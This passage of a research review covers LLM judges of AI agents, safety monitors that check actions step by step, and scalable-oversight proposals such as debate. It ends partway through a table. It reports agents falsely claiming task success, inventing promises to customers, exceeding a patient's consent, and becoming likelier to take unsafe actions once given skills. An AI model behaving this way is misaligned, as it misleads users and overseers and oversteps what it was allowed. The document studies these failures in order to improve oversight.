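Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets, but on the hard set it was only as accurate as a judge that rejects every run. Accuracy is misleading there because most runs are failures, which favours strict judges. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Qwen3.5-397B, yet it could barely tell failed runs from successful ones.

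The hard set isn't a sample of typical runs, so 69.7% doesn't estimate a judge's accuracy on them. Claude Opus 4.8 misjudged about 105 of the 1,019 runs, and 86 of those errors were in the hard set. It was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs. Runs that people disagree about are therefore a good place to look for a judge's mistakes.

### Runs that claim a success they did not reach

False passes outnumbered false alarms by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for every judge and accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

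In a typical case, the agent reports success and the judge accepts the report. One task required the agent to run "git status", which lists changes to a software project. The agent never ran it, which is an omission fault, but several judges passed the run. In another case, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data on the screen was nonzero.

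Sun, Cheng and colleagues argue that judges rely too much on the agent's account. To test this, they removed parts of the judges' input and measured how accuracy and individual verdicts changed.

| Change to the judge's input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning from the agent, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
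| No reasoning or actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

When the same judge ran twice on the same input with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots had no more effect than this random variation.

The experiment shows that judges need the text, but it doesn't show that the text misleads them. A log of actions is evidence, especially on websites, where it records what the agent typed. A more direct test of whether the text misleads judges would keep the log and change only the agent's final claim of success.

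A wrong verdict of this kind does the most damage in training, because the agent gets a reward for claiming success. The changes between repeated runs also matter in training because each run gets its own reward, whereas they average out when a developer measures accuracy over a thousand runs.

### More thinking and more judges

Letting judges reason for longer helped the weak ones most. It raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 2.8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4.

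A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. The top judges tended to misjudge the same runs, and the average kappa between their verdicts was about 0.71.

At least one of the judges was right on 99% of runs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts could help. But the figure would be high for any group that includes both very lenient and very strict judges. If one judge accepted every run and another rejected every run, one of them would always be right, but their verdicts would be useless for telling which runs succeeded.

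### Long runs and missing evidence

Sun, Cheng and colleagues also tested eight judges on runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks in which scripts check the result. On runs longer than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and their rate of false passes rose from 0.20 to 0.37. The researchers attribute this to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

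The baseline formula doesn't explain this drop, because it predicts more false alarms on long runs, not more false passes.

Longer runs may simply fail more often. False passes made up 88% of the judges' errors on OSWorld, which suggests that the rates of 0.20 and 0.37 are shares of all runs, not just of failed ones. That share grows as more runs fail, even if the judge gets no worse. A judge that accepts 40% of failed runs would produce false passes in 20% of all runs if half of them failed, and in 36% if 90% did. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AJ-Bench* that failed OSWorld runs tend to be longer than successful ones. They chose long successes and short failures for their benchmark so that judges couldn't use length as a clue.

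Some of the false passes may also be correct verdicts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check of OSWorld's scripts, which found about 35 successful runs that the scripts had rejected and no failed runs that they had accepted. In one rejected run, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. When a judge correctly accepts such a run, the benchmark counts the verdict as a false pass.

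The simplest remedy for missing evidence is to show the judge more screenshots. On the full OSReward set, increasing the number from the last one to the last 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, with no clear trend. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, repeated the test and found that more screenshots helped on the hard set. However, *StainFlow* (2026) notes that a judge can miss earlier evidence if it sees only the end of a run, but can overlook the important screenshots if it sees all of them.

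The Universal Verifier instead searches the whole run for the screenshots most relevant to each requirement of the task. On 106 web runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures. An older judge, WebVoyager, accepted 60% with its original model and 28% with the same model as the Universal Verifier. But the Universal Verifier also rejected 31% of the successful runs, compared with 18% for WebVoyager using the same model. It was therefore only slightly better at separating successes from failures, scoring 0.61 to WebVoyager's 0.54 when the share of failures accepted is subtracted from the share of successes accepted. Rosset and colleagues credit the choice of screenshots, but they also say that better lists of requirements produced about half of the improvement during development.

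Some evidence isn't in any screenshot, such as whether a file on the disk contains the new text. After the agent has finished, the judge VeriCUA can read the computer's files and databases as well as look at the screen. It checks the agent's claim of success and never takes it as proof. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared VeriCUA running on Gemini 3 Flash with the same model judging from the recorded run alone.

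| Environment | Failures accepted, from the recording | Failures accepted, with inspection | Discrimination, from the recording | Discrimination, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| OSWorld (desktop apps) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Inspection at least halved the false passes and improved discrimination in all three environments. The judge rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of success. It also declined to give a verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which the table counts as rejections. In AJ-Bench, using tools to examine the environment also improved judges' average F1 score, by 0.13 to 0.72.

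VeriCUA helped less when it had only a recording to search. On OSReward's hard set, its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 57.4% for a plain judge using the same model. Most of the hard runs are failures, so much of this gain came from being stricter, and discrimination rose only from 0.30 to 0.37. Switching to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised accuracy to 73.1% and discrimination to 0.38. On the full set, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2%, five points above the plain judge in the same study. Sun, Cheng and colleagues had measured almost the same accuracy, 87.0%, for Gemini 3 Flash with their own prompt.

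Giving judges access to the computer removed many of the false passes, so missing evidence explains a good part of them. The effect of run length is less certain. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare long and short runs that fail equally often and leave equally clear evidence.

### What training repaired

Training can require tens of thousands of verdicts, which makes the most accurate judges expensive to use. Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. Strong judges labelled the training runs, and the researchers kept only the runs on which almost all of those judges agreed. They trained the models on 96,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 more, most of them runs in which the agent falsely claimed success.

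| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Detection rate, hard set | False-alarm rate, hard set | Discrimination, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B before training | 76.7% | 14% | 2% | 0.12 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 58% | 34% | 0.24 |
| 35B before training | 82.2% | 37% | 16% | 0.21 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 60% | 31% | 0.29 |

Training mainly made the judges less lenient. The smaller model's catch rate on the hard failures rose from one in seven to more than half, but it also began to reject a third of the hard successes. Its discrimination doubled but remained well below that of Claude Opus 4.8. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning only reduced false passes at the expense of more false alarms, leaving overall discrimination almost unchanged. That tradeoff can be worthwhile when the judge is used to train an agent, because a false pass rewards the agent for a false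 claim.

The smaller judge costs $1.36 to run on all of OSReward, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.5. It remained resistant to false claims on three older benchmarks that were not used in its training. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, it caught far more failures than general-purpose Qwen models, including one about 44 times its size.

The researchers kept only runs on which strong judges agreed, which probably limits what such a judge can learn. This filter removed many doubtful labels, but also many of the difficult runs. When all the strong judges accepted the same false claim, the run stayed in the training data with the wrong label.

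## Planted faults in a customer-support agent

People often disagree about whether an agent's run succeeded, and labels from strong judges can include those judges' mistakes. Mohammadi avoids both problems by planting faults in correct runs.

### A scripted run and its faulty copy

Mohammadi's simulated support desk handles refund requests for an online shop. A fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, either pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. To create a faulty run, software makes one change at a known step and replays the actions, so the recorded results are real responses from the simulated desk.

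The clean run is the control, since it handles the same request without the fault, and Mohammadi measures discrimination on these matched pairs.

Suppose a customer is entitled to a full refund of €100. In the clean run, the agent confirms that the order is eligible, refunds €100 and tells the customer. The faulty copy skips the eligibility check but makes the same refund and sends the same reply. The refund tool allows this, as a real payment system would. The customer gets the right amount, so the fault can't be seen in the reply or the final account balance. But an agent that skips this check could also refund an ineligible order.

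Mohammadi planted 50 faults of each of six kinds and added 100 clean runs, for a total of 400 runs. He tested the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as two judges. He gave the reply-only judge the customer's request and the final reply, and instructed it not to treat missing information about the steps as evidence of a fault. He gave the step-checking judge the whole run and instructed it to check each step against the shop's procedure. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged the runs.

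| Planted fault | Right result? | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Yes | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Half the time | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No | 76% | 100% |
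| Stops early and sends a holding message | No | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | Yes | No | 33% | 0% |

When the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, it always refunds the full price. The result is wrong in half of these runs because the agent should have deducted a restocking fee.

### Why detection alone misleads

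The reply-only judge seems to catch three-quarters of the excessive refunds. But for the first four kinds of fault, it reads the same text in the faulty run as in the clean run, so it can't detect the fault. In all 151 matched pairs with these faults, it gave both runs the same verdict, so its discrimination was zero.

The judge's detection rates vary from 34% to 76% because it raises more false alarms on some requests than on others. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed on a case because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Mohammadi could plant faulty refunds only in cases that ended with a refund, where the judge raised many false alarms anyway. When he reran the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination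 was still zero.

Reporting detection separately for faults that spoil the result and faults that leave it intact, as some tests do, doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the runs with a wrong result and 45% of the faulty runs with a right one, but its discrimination on the matched pairs was only 0.39 and 0.05, respectively. More than half of its flags on runs with a wrong result were for faults that it couldn't see.

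*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly distinguishes a judge's sensitivity to errors from its readiness to raise a flag. It notes that in research on human monitors, decision aids can change people's readiness to flag without making them more sensitive to errors.

The step-checking judge caught all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. This is strong evidence that it can detect these faults, but 100 clean runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare in practice. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be wrong. The runs also had only about six steps each. If errors were independent across steps, a judge with a 3.6% false-alarm rate on six-step runs would wrongly flag about 26% of clean fifty-step runs.

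### Promises that the judge reads and accepts

The same judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", but the records contained no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and stated a confidence of 0.92.

The judge usually did consider the reply. According to a keyword search, it discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for these misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. Mohammadi used only four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, about a voucher offered as an apology, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. The overall rate of 18% therefore depends heavily on how often the voucher appeared.

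Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, and it tripled the cost. The majority verdict missed 42 promises, 32 of which the model didn't flag in any of the three attempts.

### A useless verdict with a useful location

The small model mentioned earlier, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs and so gave useless verdicts, was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the same step-checking prompt. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

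Mohammadi planted the faults at only four positions, but a judge that always named the same step would have been right only about a third of the time, compared with 75% for this model. The model must have used the content of the runs to locate the faults, even though the content had almost no effect on whether it raised a flag. Its explanations gave little sign of this, since it wrote only 15 different ones for all 400 runs.

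A developer who counted only correctly located faults would have picked this judge, which flags everything, over the 14-billion-parameter one. It located 222 of the 300 faults, compared with 217 for the larger model. Most of the larger model's misses were on runs that stopped early, where it often named a step that wasn't in the run. On the other five kinds of fault, the larger model located 209 of 250, compared with 194 for the smaller one. The smaller judge would have scored zero on ProcessBench, because scores there also depend on accuracy on correct solutions.

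The smaller model might still help locate a fault after another judge has flagged the run. Mohammadi tested it with only one prompt, so its failure to pass clean runs could be due to the prompt's wording as well as the model's size.

Asking a judge to compare two runs could hide the same weakness, because a judge that rejects every run it sees alone could still do well on comparisons. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) also damages correct originals, but asks the judge whether the original or the damaged version is better. KC lists nine ways to damage an agent's run, but reports results only for ordinary text.

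### What the judge sees and what it is asked

Mohammadi's two main judges differ in both their input and their task. To separate these effects, he tested all four combinations with the 14-billion-parameter model and published his predictions before running the tests. This time he had a clean control for every fault.

| What the judge sees | Its task | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, invented promises |
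|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The judge could detect faults that didn't change the reply only when it saw the steps. Telling it to check the steps made no difference when it couldn't see them.

When the judge could see the steps, its instructions affected how often it caught some faults. In the third row, the judge was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When told to check each step, it flagged every case of all three faults, so that instruction helped only with faults that didn't involve the refund itself.

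Neither change solved the problem of invented promises. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the records, which would be an obvious next step.

### When a model drives the agent

Planted faults show what a judge can catch, but not how often each fault occurs in practice. Mohammadi therefore had the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself instead of following the script. A program with eight fixed rules found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped before completing the task.

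The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13 runs, although it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted stops were easy to recognise because they ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter. In the seven real early stops that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent an answer that sounded like a resolution.

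The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs. It also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of them. The reply-only judge's discrimination was therefore 0.46, slightly above the step-checking judge's 0.38. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show that the reply-only judge is better, but the step-checking judge did not have the large lead here that it had on planted faults.

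These labels are also incomplete because the program can't detect invented promises or repeated lookups. All four runs that only the step-checking judge flagged contained a repeated call. Mohammadi added a rule that required the script's exact order of actions. It caught every planted repeated lookup without flagging any clean scripted runs, but it was too strict for an agent that chooses its own route, rejecting 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that the original rules had passed.

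Real failures also often involve more than one mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failures of multi-agent systems and finds that faults usually enter early, often before the step that people consider decisive. A test with one planted fault at a known step doesn't show how well a judge can distinguish the mistakes in such a sequence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a developer can't assume they will be the same for another agent.

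Mohammadi's detection rates come from one simulated shop and two small models released in 2024. Newer judges may well catch the invented promises, but no judge, however good its model, could detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged.

### Right results by the wrong route

In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the customer's case still had the right outcome. A program that checked only the final refund or referral would miss these faults. Other researchers have found many such runs among agents without planted faults.

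In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. Software checked whether the agent had the necessary permission and evidence for each action, so the results don't depend on a learned judge. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. For example, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and claimed that his consent covered it.

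The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest group of cases to 45% in the hardest. Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't saving effort. Claude Opus 5 achieved all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but the two models tied at 52.5% when a run also had to follow every rule.

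The figures are higher in two studies of customer-service agents that used language models as judges. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the type of business. In retail, Mistral Large 3 completed 68% of tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking completed 61%, but when runs with violations were excluded, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. Human reviewers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 flagged airline runs they checked. This suggests that most of the flags were right, but the review didn't measure how many violations the judge missed, and the study had no clean copies for comparison.

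In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 successful runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Many of the violations were minor, so this doesn't mean that 83% of the successes were dangerous. The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In one run, the agent cancelled the right two flights but never checked that the cancellations had gone through. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also treats skipping an available check as a reason to call a pass unearned.

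The corresponding share was lower in software development. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) classified 122 of 1,136 successful coding runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% for different models. In these runs, the agents had, for example, blindly repeated failed attempts or never tested their changes. This share measures poor working methods rather than broken rules, and it depends on the cut-off chosen for the paper's quality score.

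Conversely, an agent's reply and steps can look right when the result is wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on business tasks and found 650 runs in which the reply passed its check but the run failed another requirement. In one run, the agent checked out the same $15.50 order twice. The reply, the actions and their sequence all passed. Only a check of the final records caught the mistake, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

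## Harmful sequences of individually acceptable actions

Suppose a language model agent in an office is helping to organise a staff party. It has permission to read employees' medical records, which it uses to book health checks, and to email the caterer. It sends the caterer a list of names and foods to avoid. This is fine if the list came from the party's sign-up sheet, but if it came from the medical records, the agent has disclosed private data, even though it was allowed to read the records and to send the email.

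The email is word for word the same in both cases, so a judge that sees only the email must give the same verdict both times, however good it is. A judge that sees only the agent opening the records has nothing to flag. The fault depends on both where the information came from and where it went.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) classifies such relational faults in agents' workflows. In one type, every purchase is below the single-purchase limit, but the month's total spending can be too high if nobody checks it. Unlike the leaks between parallel programs described in the section on formal proofs, these faults are visible in the record of a single run.

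A judge that stores the right facts doesn't have to reread the whole record at every step. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterises the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a system run, and specifies them with automata, simple machines that move from one state to another. In the party example, the automaton would need only two states, one for before the agent reads the medical records and one for after. In the second state, the monitor would hold every email to an outsider. This would stop the leak, but also an email telling the caterer where to park. To tell the two emails apart, a monitor has to determine where their contents came from, which often takes judgement.

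### Calling a run unsafe and naming the cause

Two benchmarks test whether judges can recognise an unsafe run and explain what went wrong. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic runs, about half of them unsafe. The judge reads a complete run and calls it safe or unsafe. For the unsafe runs, it also chooses the source of the risk from 8 categories, the agent's failure from 14 and the resulting harm from 10. The first two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

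| Judge | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Source correct | Failure correct | Harm correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% | 24.8% | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 89% | 61% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| People (50 unsafe runs) | – | – | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| Random guess | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

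GPT-5.4 classified most of the unsafe runs as unsafe, but it correctly identified the agent's failure only about twice as often as random guessing. AgentDoG, a small judge trained on agents' runs, was the most accurate of the three judges at identifying causes but the least accurate at separating safe runs from unsafe ones.

Some of the difficulty comes from the categories, several of which have similar meanings. People matched the official failure label only two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 similar runs, which raised its accuracy at naming the source from 6.6% to 32.2%. A judge may therefore score low on causes because it hasn't learned the labelling scheme, even if it interprets the run correctly.

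ATBench has no labels for single steps, but *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does. Its runs average 24 steps, and the danger in them comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact, rather than from anyone attacking or misleading it. The judge decides whether a run is unsafe, then lists the risky steps and assigns each to one of five kinds of mistake. The table covers the 536 synthetic runs. Its first three columns are again calculated from published scores, and the last two are F1 scores, which penalise both missed steps and wrongly listed ones.

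| Judge | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Discrimination | Risky steps located | Located, with the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 11% | 0.84 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83% | 15% | 0.68 | 55.9 | 43.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 12% | 0.64 | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% | 0.63 | 59.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% | 0.45 | 56.2 | 44.4 |

When the judges had to choose among twelve narrower kinds of mistake, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell further, to 36.1.

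People found locating steps about as hard as judging whole runs, so the models' difficulty in locating steps is real. Their lower score for locating steps is partly to be expected, since there are many steps to choose from and only two possible verdicts on a run, but the scoring was also generous, because an answer up to three steps away from the right one still counted. On the benchmark's own measure for whole runs, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, people scored 91.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3.

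Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between judging runs and locating risky steps is 0.74. It falls to 0.47 without three small Qwen models, which did badly at both. As in AgentProcessBench, the correlation is weaker among the stronger judges.

### Evidence spread over a long record

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways evidence of danger can be hard to see. The evidence is *sparse* if a long, otherwise harmless record contains at most three revealing passages. It is *delayed* if an early clue matters only because of something at least four turns later. It is *compositional* if no passage is unsafe alone and the danger comes from combining two or more, as in the party example.

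Their judge, also called TRACE, first compresses the whole record into 16 vectors, then rereads the full record alongside them. MAGE, an earlier judge, instead keeps short notes that it updates during the run, so it must select what to keep before it is clear which details will matter. Hong and colleagues compared five judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

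| Judge | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 44.8% | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| AgentAuditor, which looks up safety guidelines | 52.1% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on safety verdicts | 57.2% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| MAGE | 61.3% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| TRACE | 70.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% |

The other four judges did worst on compositional evidence, where none was much better than chance. TRACE did about equally well on all three kinds. Its lead over MAGE was 9 points on sparse evidence and about 20 on the other two kinds, which fits the explanation that MAGE's notes lose the connections between distant events. Even so, TRACE missed 39% of the unsafe compositional cases.

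These cases come from LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts. Their parts are mostly passages of writing, so the result may not carry over to actions. A stronger model may also have less trouble. In ATBench, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 96% of the long runs in which an early event became dangerous only later, compared with 73.7% of all runs.

Hong and colleagues also examined TRACE's mistakes on agents' runs and concluded that the cases it missed mostly involve causal links across steps, such as private information moving from an internal system to an outside recipient. However, they give no counts, and only two of the four missed cases they describe clearly fit. In one of the other two, an agent speeds up an assembly line because the user thinks it is too slow. That single action is dangerous by itself, and to recognize this the judge would need to know the machine's safe speed, which isn't in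 the record.

### Alarming words without a violation

Judges also flag safe runs that sound dangerous. Hong and colleagues describe two that TRACE labeled unsafe. In the first, a user asks for a home security system to switch off when their phone joins the home Wi-Fi, and the agent sets this up. TRACE flagged the run because it involved disarming a security system, without accounting for the owner's consent. In the second, a user asks for an analysis of a file, and the agent reads it and correctly reports that it looks malicious. TRACE flagged this run because it treated reading harmful code as running it.

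Matched pairs can expose a judge that flags too much, as in Mohammadi's tests. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 327 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. A small Qwen model flagged both runs in 55.0% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 36.4%. After training, it flagged both in 16.5% and judged both correctly in 75.5%.

Part of that training used the judge's own false alarms. The judge wrote rules explaining why an apparent violation was harmless, and the researchers' system kept a rule only if it marked as harmless at least half of the false alarms it was tested on and none of the similar real violations. Using only explanations of violations had reduced the share of safe runs that the judge left undisturbed from 79.1% to 77.1%. Adding the rules raised it to 80.0%.

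### When the risk becomes visible and when harm occurs

A correct verdict on a finished run may come too late to help. StepSafe, the judge that Gu and colleagues trained, therefore checks each action before the agent carries it out. Their training data marks three points in an unsafe run:

- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible
- the boundary, the step that breaks the policy
- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent no longer averts the harm

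The signal, the boundary and the last preventable step can coincide. In the party example, the signal might be the step that copies medical notes into a draft for the caterer, the boundary the step that schedules the email, and the last preventable step the one that sends it. StepSafe learns to let the agent continue before the signal, ask a question between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at or after the boundary. Opening the records is not a reason to intervene, since the agent often has to open them.

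The next table covers 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. A run counts as interrupted if the judge intervenes at any step (the any-flag rule). Discrimination also credits flags that come too late.

| Judge | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% | 0.64 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% | 0.54 |
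| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 51.3% | −0.08 |

ShieldAgent let the fewest harms through, but it interrupted two-thirds of the safe runs. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are built to recognise harmful text, and Gu and colleagues note that the violations these two models missed often look harmless on their own. Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs, but only 24.4% before it was too late.

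Language models chose and checked the three points in each run, so some may be wrong. An early intervention may reflect either foresight or a false alarm about something else.

### Harmless instructions and harmful requests

An agent's instructions can also be acceptable by themselves but contribute to harm when combined with a request. Many agents use "skills", reusable written procedures for tasks such as publishing a page or recovering from an error. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills with no harmful content make agents more likely to act on harmful requests.

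Five models attempted 316 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one, from benchmarks of household tasks, online tools and computer use. Each model tried every request with and without skills, most of which came from earlier successes on harmless tasks. Skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by 10.3 points, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose for every model on every benchmark.

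The relevance of the skills mattered. The share was 43.4% with randomly chosen skills, almost the same as with none, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, so longer instructions can't explain the increase.

Zhang and colleagues compared individual runs of one model, Qwen3-30B, with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but didn't achieve the harmful goal, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would have passed those runs.

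A judge that reviewed the skills alone would have approved them all. Zhang and colleagues instead had a checker review each proposed action together with the request and the history. This table gives the share of harmful requests on which Qwen3-30B took an unsafe action.

| Tasks | No skills | Skills | No skills, actions checked | Skills, actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 71.3% | 86.7% | 38.7% | 44.0% |
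| Online tools | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | 53.8% | 66.2% | 16.9% | 20.0% |

Checking removed much of the danger but lowered success on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points. The remaining unsafe actions weren't necessarily relational faults, because the requests were harmful from the start and the checker may have misjudged some plainly unsafe actions.

### The same judges on actions and on runs

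None of these studies scores a judge on isolated actions and then on the runs that contain them. *StepGuard* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for the same judges, but on different datasets. GPT-5.4 averaged 83.0% on whole runs and 81.3% on steps, while StepGuard's own judge averaged 83.0% and 84.8%. These gaps are hard to interpret because accuracy varies far more between datasets. GPT-5.4's accuracy on steps was 93.9% on one dataset and 68.8% on the other, and its accuracy on runs ranged from 65.9% to 91.8%.

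In a closer comparison from HINTBench, Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed these partial runs with parts of safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 88% of the complete unsafe runs but only about 40% of the partial ones. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 24% to about 7%, and its discrimination fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

The judge was therefore much better at judging a finished run than at recognising the first risky action when it happened, even when it could see the whole history up to that point. A finished run often shows the consequences of a mistake. It also gives the judge more chances to find a mistake, since the unsafe runs in HINTBench contain 2.3 risky steps on average.

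## Debate and other plans that build large judgements from small ones

Some work is too long or too technical for one person to judge. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to supervise such work by combining many small judgements. Each depends on an assumption about how those judgements combine.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose someone wants help deciding where to travel, an example that the researcher Beth Barnes uses on the podcast AXRP (2021).

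Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A model first learns small tasks, such as looking up flight prices, by imitating a person. The person then answers a larger question with the model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the person and model working together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly teaches M to imitate Amp(M). If every question splits into ten smaller ones, three levels of splitting produce a thousand small questions.

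*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help people evaluate other agents. An agent trained to check prices might help a person evaluate a second agent that plans whole trips, and the second might help evaluate a third with a still broader task.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as a method in which a human divides a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time. Ought developed the idea and later used it to evaluate arguments, with each judge seeing only one step.

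In debate, two models might each propose a destination and criticise the other's choice, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested a simple version in *AI safety via debate*. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose six pixels to show it.

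Debate is attractive because the judge may need to examine only one disputed point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows to which version of a software library the program uses. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

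| Proposal | The split | Who judges the pieces | What carries the verdict to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
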